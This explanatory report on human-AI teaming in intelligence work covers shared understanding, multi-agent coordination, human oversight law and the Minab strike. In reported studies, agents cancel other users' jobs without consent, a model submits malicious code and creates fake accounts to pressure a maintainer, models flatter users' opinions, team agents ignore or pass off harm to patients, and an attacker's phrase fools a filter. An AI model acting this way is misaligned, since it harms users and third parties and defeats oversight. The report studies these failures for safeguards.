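An AI system can learn what its user wants from her instructions, from how she works and by asking her. Asking is usually the surest way, but it interrupts her, so it makes sense only when guessing would probably cause her more trouble than the question would.

CHART calls this priority "shared understanding". A system should understand an analyst's goal and context, base its recommendations on them, and adapt when either changes. For the analyst who asked an agent about a shipping company, the goal was to find any link between the company's owners and a man under sanctions, and the context included a meeting at noon. If the meeting's subject changed at 11.30 to the cargo of one ship, the agent would have to change its work too.

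### What human teams share

Psychologists use the term "shared mental model" for a picture of the work that team members have in common. According to *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, it can cover the equipment, the task, the team members and how they work together. In the shipping case, the agent misunderstood the task, and the analyst misunderstood the equipment if he thought the agent could search every company register. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* warns that such misunderstandings lead people to delegate the wrong things.

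Common ground is a related idea from the study of conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines it as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Its example is two pianists playing a duet, who must play the same piece and keep time with each other. An analyst and an agent could likewise agree on a report about the owners and still fail because the report arrives five minutes late.

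Human teams with better team cognition, which includes shared mental models, tend to perform better. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) combined 107 studies and found a correlation of 0.35 between the two. Team cognition therefore accounts statistically for about 12 per cent of the variation in performance (0.35 squared). Some of the correlation may arise because success helps a team to think alike. The correlation was higher, at 0.41, in teams that depended heavily on outsiders, as all-source analysts do.

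Team cognition also includes knowing who knows what. Niler and colleagues cite earlier work in which this knowledge predicted performance better than shared mental models did. That is encouraging for work with AI, because an analyst and a model often have different information. The analyst mostly needs to know what information the model has been given, and the model needs a way to identify which colleague to consult.

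Findings about human teams may not fully apply to people working with AI. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on people working with AI, suggests using the differences between people and AI instead of copying human teamwork.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A system can estimate a user's goal from what the user does. Suppose the analyst who made the shipping request could want to know either who owns the company or where its ships have been. Based on his team's past requests, the system starts with a 40 per cent chance that he wants ownership and a 60 per cent chance that he wants movements. He then opens a company register, as do 70 per cent of people interested in ownership and 20 per cent of people interested in movements. The system multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and scales the results to total 100 per cent, which gives 70 per cent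 for ownership and 30 per cent for movements.

| Possible goal | Starting probability | Chance of opening the register | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 40% | 70% | 0.28 | 70% |
| Ship movements | 60% | 20% | 0.12 | 30% |

This method is called Bayesian updating. After one click, ownership is the more likely goal, but the system would still be wrong 30% of the time if it acted on that assumption.

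The method can be slow to detect a change of goal. Suppose that after a morning of similar clicks the system puts the chance that the analyst is interested in ownership at 99.9 per cent. His goal then changes, and he starts opening maps of port visits, which people interested in movements open six times as often as people interested in ownership. A system that treats goals as fixed needs four maps before it rates movements as more likely. One that allows a 5 per cent chance of a change before each click needs only two, but it will sometimes abandon the right goal because he glanced at a couple of maps.

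A goal that isn't on the system's list is a harder problem. If the analyst wants to know whether the company's accountant might become a source, the system can't infer that from his clicks, however many he makes. He could tell the system his goal, unless security rules prevent him from entering it.

Learning from behaviour also means monitoring staff. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* argues that agents need a model of their human teammates' state, and cites work in which automatic monitoring for excessive workload led team members to shift tasks among themselves. Such monitoring could help a tired analyst, but if she knows the system records every search, she may avoid looking into an odd theory that could be right.

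### When the system should ask

If the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the analyst wants a report on ownership and a 30 per cent chance that he wants one on movements, it can start on the ownership report or ask him. Suppose the right report has a value of 10 to the analyst and the wrong one has a value of −10, because he reads it and then has to start again. Starting at once has an average value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. A question that settles the matter gives 10, minus a penalty for the time and trouble of asking, so asking is better if that penalty is less than 6.

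The limit depends on how sure the system is and how much harm a mistake would do. At 95 per cent certainty, acting at once is worth 9, and asking is better only if it reduces the value by less than 1. But if the wrong action would be worth minus 100, perhaps because the agent would send a request to a foreign partner, acting is worth 4.5 and the limit rises to 5.5. An agent that asked only when it was unsure would fail to ask in cases like this, where a mistake is unlikely but very harmful.

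People's answers can be unclear too. If the answer leads the agent to the right goal only nine times in ten, asking is worth 8 before counting the interruption, so in the original example the limit falls from 6 to 4. A fast agent could also avoid the question by preparing both reports and putting a one-line summary of each at the top. This is better than asking if the extra reading burdens the analyst less than the interruption would.

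Small doubts add up over a long task. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of interpreting each of 20 steps correctly, and its errors are independent, it has only a 36 per cent chance of getting all 20 right. The doubt at any single step may be too small to justify a question, but a short check is probably worthwhile before the agent spends two hours on what could be the wrong company.

Language models often do too little to establish common ground with their users. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists habits that earlier research found harmful to common ground. Models tend to answer in a single turn, write too much and leave the user to do most of the work of reaching an understanding. They also give signs of understanding that are weak evidence they have understood. For example, an agent that replies "understood" gives an analyst nothing to correct.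 If it replies that it will check the owners against the sanctions list and skip the fleet, the analyst can quickly spot a mistake.

### MITRE's ten requirements

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, tried to turn findings like these into design requirements before today's language models existed. Its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) groups the requirements under ten themes, four of which matter most for shared understanding.

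| Theme | What it requires | In the shipping case |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The user can see what the system is doing, its progress and its sources | The agent lists the registers it has searched and the one it couldn't open |
| Predictability | The user can tell what the system will do next | The agent shows that it will turn to the fleet after the owners |
| Directability | The user can easily redirect, stop or override the system | The analyst tells it to drop the fleet and keep working on the owners |
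| Common ground | The user and the system share relevant beliefs, assumptions and intentions, and keep them up to date | The agent states the purpose it has assumed, and the analyst corrects it |

The other six are directing attention to important changes, exploring several solutions, adapting to the unexpected, supporting calibrated trust, presenting information clearly and involving users in the design.

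McDermott and colleagues wrote the guide because designers of working systems rarely used existing guidance. They advise developers to adapt the requirements to each system by interviewing at least three to five experts in every role that will use it. Each interview lasts about 90 minutes, so a system for linguists, analysts and managers would need at least 13 or 14 hours of interviews, which is much less work than building a tool that analysts don't want.

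The themes are still a sensible checklist for an AI agent, but predictability has become harder to achieve. A language model may plan the same task differently each time, and an agent may change its plan after every search. The requirements can also conflict. An agent that reports every step is easy to observe, but an analyst with a noon deadline won't have time to read the reports. CHART could test how much of this information analysts use, and whether they can use it to redirect an agent before it wastes an hour.

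### Facts that arrive in pieces

An investigation rarely starts with all the facts in one message. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how AI agents cope with this in a simulated clinic with a full calendar. An agent had to book urgent patients before their deadlines by moving routine appointments, then rebook the patients it had displaced. Each patient's information came in one call in some scenarios and was spread over two to five calls in others. The table shows how often a single agent handling all the calls got both the urgent booking and the rebooking right.

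| Model | Facts in one call | Facts over several calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 84.6% |

The agent received every fact in both conditions, so missing information can't explain its lower scores. Sonnet 5's score fell by 29 points, while Opus 5's hardly changed. An agency that tested a model by giving it a complete briefing could therefore badly overestimate how well it would handle a case that builds up over a week. The ranking would also mislead, because Opus 5 came last with complete briefings and second with scattered facts.

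CHART could run a similar test with closed investigations. Some agents would get the whole case at once and others would get it in five messages, one of which would change the goal. The researchers could then count how many steps each agent took towards the old goal after the change.

### When the system learns what its user expects

A system that adapts to an analyst may learn her opinions along with her goals. Suppose she wants to know what a shipment of engines is for and suspects drones. She opens every report that mentions drones and skips those about farm machinery. The system could infer that she wants reports about drones and show her more of them. It can't distinguish her goal from her suspicion using her clicks alone, because they are consistent with both.

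*A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), the National Academies' research agenda for US intelligence analysis, explains that people tend to look for evidence that supports a theory they hold. The survey describes a future system that would learn from analysts' search routines and their ratings of what it found. If an analyst gave high ratings to reports she agreed with, the system would make her bias worse. It would also search for evidence against the leading theories, which would help as long as analysts' ratings didn't affect that search.

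Language models can also agree with a user directly, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. Suppose the analyst is 60 per cent sure that the engines are for drones, and she consults a model that would be right 80 per cent of the time if it judged the evidence independently. If the model agrees with her, she should become 86 per cent sure. But suppose that in half the cases where it would have disagreed, it agrees with her instead. Its agreement should then make her only 69 per cent sure.

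The lost warnings matter more. In 100 such cases, she would be wrong in 40. The independent model would disagree with her in 32 of those, but the one that gives in would disagree in only 16. She couldn't tell from a single answer which model she was using, and she might well prefer the more agreeable one.

The experiments with planted hints suggest that an analyst's opinion could influence a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. CHART could measure this by giving a model the same evidence with no opinion, with the opinion that the engines are for drones, and with the opinion that they are for tractors. Repeating each version would separate the effect of the opinion from ordinary variation in the model's answers. An analyst's opinion is sometimes good evidence, so CHART could also use closed cases to check whether the changes made the answers worse.

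In the meantime, analysts can tell a model what they need to find out without telling it what they expect to find. For example, an analyst could ask "What are these engines for?" instead of "Show that these engines are for drones." This won't always work, because her reason for suspecting drones may be context the model needs. She could ask for its judgement first and give her reasons afterwards.

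### Several people with several agents

Understanding each user separately isn't enough when their goals compete. Suppose six analysts each have an agent that sends recordings to the same small team of linguists. Every agent marks its recordings as urgent, so a call about an attack next week waits behind forty calls about last year's invoices.

Paliskara and colleagues studied this kind of problem with five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. They compared a coordinator (one agent serving all the users) with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The teams did worse on average in all four settings, even when their agents could message each other.

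One setting resembles the linguists' queue. Between four and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, and the score was the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible. With Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64 per cent and the team 30 per cent. With Sonnet 5, they scored 32 and 12 per cent. As teams grew from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

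Models also differed in how they treated other people's work. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An agency that looked only at total output might therefore choose agents that cancel an analyst's translation without telling her.

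Agents often read each other's messages too late to use them. In another setting, agents placed group orders or made bookings, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 per cent of completed team runs. But the agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of them, because it could place the order without checking its messages first. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and blocked the agent from ordering until it had read all its messages. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these reruns met the request, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the block. A similar block could stop an agent from submitting a report before it has read a linguist's correction.

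In the clinic, teams whose agents couldn't message each other did as well as or better than teams whose agents could, with every model except GPT-5.6-terra. The agents without messaging still shared the calendar and the patient notes. Good shared notes may be enough for some intelligence work too, and an analyst can read them more easily than hundreds of messages between agents.

Clear priorities helped the clinic's agents. When the researchers told them to insist on same-day bookings, act on information from other callers and book before ending a call, the Opus 5 team's score rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator, which didn't have these instructions, scored 84.3 per cent. In the computing setting, adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the Claude teams at every size. But letting only a lead place the group orders made almost no difference, so an agency would have to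 find out why its agents were failing before it chose a remedy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) attributes much of a similar gap in safety to diffusion of responsibility among agents.

The users in these settings were simulated, and the researchers designed the scenarios to make requests conflict, so the results don't show how often agents would fail in an ordinary office. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (Qadri et al., 2026) reports on a real workplace, where several teams at a large technology company shared one AI agent that acted on its own initiative. The agent disrupted people's unwritten rules for working together. For instance, an analyst may know never to interrupt a certain linguist before a deadline, though nobody has written that down for an agent to read.

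Secrecy makes a single coordinator harder to use in an intelligence agency. The coordinator would have to see every analyst's requests, including those about cases the other analysts aren't cleared to know about, and anyone who broke into it would learn what the whole team was investigating. A ranked list of priorities would reveal much less. In the fourth setting, where agents competed to get software changes into a release, Opus 5 agents that knew the manager's order of priorities did about as well without a coordinator as with one. The linguists' manager could give every agent a similar list, though someone would still have to decide whose case came first.

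## Which decisions should people keep, and who is accountable?

People should keep the decisions that the law assigns to a named person and those that could cause serious, irreversible harm. For most other decisions, an AI system can act first, as long as someone sets its limits, checks a sample of its work and is accountable for the results. A person who approves every action without time to read the requests has very little control, but still causes delays and takes the blame.

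### Degrees of human control

The simplest way to tell how much control a person has is to ask what happens if she does nothing.

| Degree of control | Intelligence example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| She decides, with AI advice | An analyst reads a model's view that a shipment of engines is for drones, then writes her own judgement | There is no judgement |
| She approves each action | An agent drafts a request to a foreign partner for a broker's bank records, and an officer has to approve it | The request stays in the queue |
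| She can only intervene | An agent blocks suspicious connections to a hospital's network while an analyst watches | The agent carries on |

The analyst can have less control in practice than the table suggests. With ten minutes left, she may paste the model's conclusion about the engines into her assessment, approving a judgement she did not make herself.

When she can only intervene, the agent's speed matters most. If it blocks ten connections a second and she needs three minutes to notice a mistake and stop it, the agent will have blocked 1,800 connections. She would have more control, even while looking at another screen, if the agent had to pause after every 50 blocks and could never cut off the blood bank without her approval.

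Agents are also working alone for longer. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the UK's AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown about fivefold a year. He also described incidents over the summer in which agents that operators had left to work for hours or days took consequential actions nobody had intended. In a July test by the AI Security Institute, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute had run the test without the model's cyber safeguards and said that no harm resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026).

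If a filter discards a phone call before anyone hears it, no analyst can step in and recover it. People can control such a filter only by setting its rules beforehand and testing it afterwards. For example, they could keep a small random sample of the calls it would discard and have a linguist check them, if the law allows it.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time, the right information, the competence to judge it and the authority to refuse. An analyst who gets 300 requests an hour has 12 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can check 30 of them and has to approve or refuse the other 270 unread.

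More time won't help if she sees only the agent's summary or can't read the language of the original message. She may also lack the authority to refuse, even if she has a "refuse" button. If her manager treats every refusal as a delay she has to justify, while approvals need no explanation, she will probably approve the doubtful cases.

An agency can test whether its reviewers are catching an agent's errors by counting the requests they refuse. If the agent gets 2 per cent of its requests wrong and a reviewer catches half of those, she should refuse about ten requests in every 1,000, and the chance that she would refuse none is about 1 in 23,000. If she has refused none, either the agent makes far fewer errors than the agency thinks or she is missing them. The agency could find out which by planting errors in some requests and checking whether she refuses them.

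Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people who see an AI's answer catch roughly half to two-thirds of its errors. Security analysts in Bono's phishing trial caught about half, and non-experts in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment caught closer to two-thirds. Reviewers outside experiments might do worse, because they have less reason to stay alert when errors are rare. Bono's analysts had two planted errors in 25 emails, while a reviewer's agent might make only one error in 500 requests.

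Adding a second reviewer may help less than an agency expects. If each reviewer misses 46 per cent of errors, as Bono's analysts did, and their misses are independent, only 21 per cent get past both. But two people who see the same verdict and summary tend to miss the same errors, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking.

### The law that binds GCHQ

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 limits what GCHQ can leave to AI, because it gives some decisions to particular people. GCHQ normally needs a warrant to intercept someone's communications or hack a device. A minister, usually the Foreign Secretary, must decide that the warrant is necessary, for instance to protect national security or prevent serious crime. The minister must also decide that it is proportionate, meaning that the aim justifies the intrusion and that less intrusive methods wouldn't do.

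A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then reviews the minister's reasons. The warrant takes effect only if the judge approves it. Officials call this the double lock. In an urgent case, the warrant can take effect before the judge approves it, but the judge must rule within three working days.

Proportionality can rule out a method that works. Suppose GCHQ wants to find out who is buying drone engines through a freight company with 5,000 customers. Using a model to search every customer's messages might be the fastest way. But if intercepting two brokers' messages would probably identify the buyer, searching the messages of thousands of innocent people would be hard to justify, however accurate the model was.

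The double lock gives less control over what happens after collection. A bulk warrant can cover the communications of huge numbers of people, and staff may examine the material only for purposes listed in the warrant, and only where the examination is necessary and proportionate. If a model ranks a million of those communications, neither the minister nor the judge sees the ranking. Control then depends on GCHQ's staff and on inspections by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, who also heads the Judicial Commissioners.

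Leveson's office, IPCO, oversees more than 600 public authorities and carried out 393 inspections in 2024, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Its budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before, and IPCO warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough.

The same report shows why approval rates are hard to interpret. In 2024 the judges approved 141 of 144 requests to keep material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality. They may have been too lenient, or the agencies may have asked only when they had a good case. An outsider can't tell which without seeing the requests, and would have the same problem judging an officer who approved 98 per cent of an agent's requests.

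A warrant also doesn't show that a method works. In IPCO's report for 2025, published in October 2026, Leveson disclosed that flawed GCHQ intelligence had led to innocent people being suspected of terrorism-related crime. Martin (2026) reports in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that on five occasions officers stopped people at ports or airports, detained them and copied their devices. GCHQ's method for finding unknown suspects had failed because one internet application worked in an unusual way. Leveson accepted that the agency could not have foreseen this. Martin doesn't attribute the mistake to AI, but an AI system with a hidden flaw could cause the same harm even if a minister and a judge had approved every warrant.

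### What the overseers have said about AI

In 2024, IPCO set out which uses of AI it is interested in. These cover systems that help to prepare applications for investigatory powers, carry out authorised activity, analyse the data, or manage how long an agency keeps it and who receives it. They also include ordinary office software with AI features. IPCO is particularly concerned that AI could increase the scale, speed or depth of intrusion, including into the lives of people who are not under investigation. Its inspectors now use this framework to find AI systems they should examine.

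IPCO also gets advice from its Technology Advisory Panel, which has six experts, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*. Panel members took part in an inspection of GCHQ in 2024. The panel has written a framework for judging whether an AI model is a proportionate way to achieve an aim. According to IPCO (2025), the framework supports the legal test but does not replace it. IPCO is also exploring AI for its own work, and has promised to keep "a human in the loop" and not to hand its decisions to AI.

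Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has said much less in public. It oversees GCHQ's policies, spending and operations, but in mid-2025 it listed only two current inquiries, on cloud technologies and on a loss of data about Afghans seeking relocation. It does not appear to have published an inquiry into AI since. The cloud inquiry could be relevant, because agencies may run large models on cloud services. But the committee's report and the government's reply were both closed, according to a statement by the then prime minister, Starmer (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*.

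The committee's chair, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards for the committee's independence, and blamed the Cabinet Office's control over its staff and resources, according to The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference*. The Cabinet Office has also led AI adoption across the civil service since July 2026, so a critical inquiry into government AI could embarrass the department that controls the committee's staffing.

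Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) argues that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps on AI, and calls for bans on some uses, especially automated decisions. The campaign group had to infer much of what the intelligence agencies do from limited public information and other countries' practices, so its legal criticisms are better supported than its account of how the agencies currently use AI.

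More openness is possible. In June 2026 New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence published *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), which summarises a review of how the country's two intelligence agencies used AI or planned to use it. One of them, the GCSB, does much the same job as GCHQ. A similar UK summary would give CHART's researchers a public starting point.

All this oversight depends on honest and complete information. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show Leveson certain documents, the first such refusal by a public authority, and he didn't get them until September 2024. In July 2026 a watchdog criticised MI5 for misleading courts about an informant (ABC News, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026). An inspector of AI would need logs of what each system did and what the reviewer saw, and the agency under inspection would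 keep those logs.

### Accreditation of AI systems

In the 2024 CETaS study, Hughes and colleagues proposed a formal accreditation programme for AI used in intelligence analysis. Each model would have to meet minimum standards for robustness, security and transparency, with a record of its biases and what developers had done about them. Each organisation would test whether a system suited a particular problem, and the programme would accredit that testing process too.

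Accrediting the process is the better part of the idea. A certificate for one version of a language model may be out of date within months, but a good test for mistranslated phone calls can be reused on the next version. Such a test would also help reviewers, who can't measure a model's error rate during a shift.

Accreditation doesn't move responsibility to the people who issue the certificate. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the team producing an assessment remains ultimately responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of the AI methods behind it. This is reasonable if the team can get those figures, but if a supplier keeps them secret, the team would be responsible for something it couldn't check.

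*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants those best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it. For a translation model, that could mean the supplier answers for an untested update, GCHQ for using the model on a dialect it had never tested, and the analyst for ignoring a clear warning.

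### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. At least 123 children died, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

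US forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that analyses satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. Citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, Bloomberg blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) also described ignored warnings.

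Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

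These accounts could all be true. The software may have worked as designed on old data, an officer may have approved the target, and the staff may still have relied on the system too much. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public doesn't know who approved the strike, what that person saw or how long the decision took.

According to Newsweek, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes per target. But more time with an old image wouldn't have helped if the image didn't show a school. Someone needed to get a new image and have the authority to delay the strike until it arrived.

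An officer with a paper list and the same image might have made the same mistake, so the case doesn't prove that AI caused the deaths. But AI can still lead to more such mistakes by increasing the number of decisions. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. At that scale, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 13 or 14 wrong targets. There is little sign so far that military AI makes up for this by making targeting more careful. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of military AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

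Hudson criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would also be useful in intelligence work, though the public account might have to leave out secrets. Before deploying a system, an agency could decide who must stop it after a serious mistake, who investigates and which records the investigators get. Agreeing on this afterwards is much harder, because everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

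### Responsibility in a team of AI agents

Responsibility can also disappear among AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams*, by Srinivasan and colleagues, compared single agents with teams built from the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

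The researchers set two conflicting goals, so the agents had to choose between lives and money. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, but the budget would pay for treating only 14.

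Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An agency therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent.

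Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data. When they found that it missed patients, they more often ignored the problem, made excuses for it or left it to another agent. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models, but fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it. Diffusion explained less of the gap in the news task.

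The table shows how much each change improved the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team.

| Change | Estimated gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 |
| Safety lead only | 26 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24 |
| Safety document only | 15 |
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) |

The safety lead was one of the coding agents, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The manager agent wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

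The study covered only Claude models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had avoided responsibility. Even so, the remedy is easy enough to try. If several agents defended a hospital's network, one could be responsible for checking that the blood bank stayed connected, whichever agent had made the last change. A person would still have to answer for the outcome, because nobody can usefully discipline an agent or question it in court. CHART could test whether a human safety lead does better than an AI one, and how many agents one person can oversee.

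### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

The hardest objection to human approval is that it can make decisions worse. When an AI is more accurate than people, their involvement often makes its decisions less accurate, and requiring their approval involves them in every decision.

Suppose an agent proposes to block 1,000 connections and is right about 960. A reviewer catches half of the 40 mistakes but also refuses 5 per cent of the correct blocks, which is 48. With the 20 mistakes she missed, that makes 68 errors instead of 40, and the agency has also paid for the reviewer's time. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the agency should let the agent act alone.

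A wrong block and a wrong refusal may not do equal harm. Her 20 catches outweigh her 48 wrong refusals if a wrong block does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Cutting off a blood bank could easily be that much worse than leaving one suspicious connection open for another minute. During a fast attack, the reverse might be true, because the open connection could let the attacker into the whole network.

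Supporters of human approval also argue that average accuracy doesn't measure everything that matters, including legality. A model can correctly identify engine smugglers even if the search that found them was disproportionate. This is a strong reason for people to decide whom to investigate and how far to intrude, but a weak one for making them check every translation, which the law doesn't require.

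Responsibility is a less straightforward reason to leave a decision with a person. A minister can explain a warrant to a court or to Parliament and can lose office over it, while a model can't. But an officer's approval is worth having only if she could realistically have refused. If she had 12 seconds and an old photograph, her signature doesn't provide much accountability, and punishing her would protect the managers who set the pace.

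Deception may be the best reason for people to keep some decisions. An opponent who discovers a phrase that makes a model treat any message as harmless will use it in the messages that matter most. If five messages in 1,000 come from that opponent and the model misses all five, its overall accuracy falls by no more than half a percentage point, so the agency would miss the attack.

People fall for tricks too, and Bono's trial suggests that a "harmless" verdict makes them more likely to miss a threat. The best defence is probably to have a person check some messages without seeing the model's verdict, because a trick designed for the model may not work on her. A random sample of a few dozen would usually contain none of the five, so she would need to choose some messages at random and others because they concern a known opponent.

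The case for having a person approve each action is weak for frequent actions that an agency can easily reverse and score, such as blocking a connection for ten minutes. The agency would use the same staff better by having them set limits and do blind checks. The case for a human decision is much stronger for a warrant, an arrest or a missile strike, provided the person can get more evidence and say no. CHART could compare these arrangements by giving each the same number of staff hours, planting some deceptive cases and adding up the harm from every error, including delay.

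## Does working with AI weaken people's own skills?

Working with AI can make people worse at a task when they next do it alone, especially if they used the AI to get answers instead of explanations. It is much less clear whether experienced professionals gradually lose their skills, which researchers call deskilling.

An analyst's work can improve while her own ability declines, so a study has to measure the two separately. The table uses a linguist working with a translation model to illustrate four things that people often confuse.

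| What the study measures | Example | A suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with AI | She translates more accurately with the model's help | Give the model to a random half of the linguists and compare everyone's work |
| Performance after AI is taken away | The model goes offline and she finishes the batch alone | Have a random half work with the model, then test everyone without it |
| Learning a new skill | A trainee learns a dialect while using the model | Do the same with beginners, and test them again weeks later on unfamiliar material |
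| Keeping an old skill | She can still translate well alone after three years with the model | Test experienced linguists without the model before they get it and for years afterwards, alongside similar linguists who don't have it |

Most of the known benefits of AI are improvements in how people perform while using it. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these don't show whether the users could do the same tasks alone. Experiments can show this, but they are small and mostly involve students and beginners. GCHQ would have the same problem with its own logs, which could show that a team now finishes translations twice as fast, but not whether the team could still produce them without the model.

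### What happens when the AI is taken away

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the US. They randomly assigned participants to work with or without GPT-5, then tested everyone without it.

In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and mistakes didn't affect their pay, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

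The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The table shows how people did on the last three questions, which everyone answered without AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, others | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
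| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. It also skipped more, though in the second experiment that difference could be due to chance. Skipping explains only part of the gap. In the first experiment, the AI group correctly solved about 71 per cent of the problems it attempted, compared with 82 per cent for the others.

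The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying from GPT-5. They excluded 25 per cent of the people without AI and only 3 per cent of those with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment they used a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap fell from 16 percentage points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions.

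In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used GPT-5 to get answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked it for hints or clarification. But people chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The 37 people who had GPT-5 but said they never used it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for people who never had it. Neither of these groups had any help from AI, so the difference probably comes from the kind of people who choose not to use AI when they have it.

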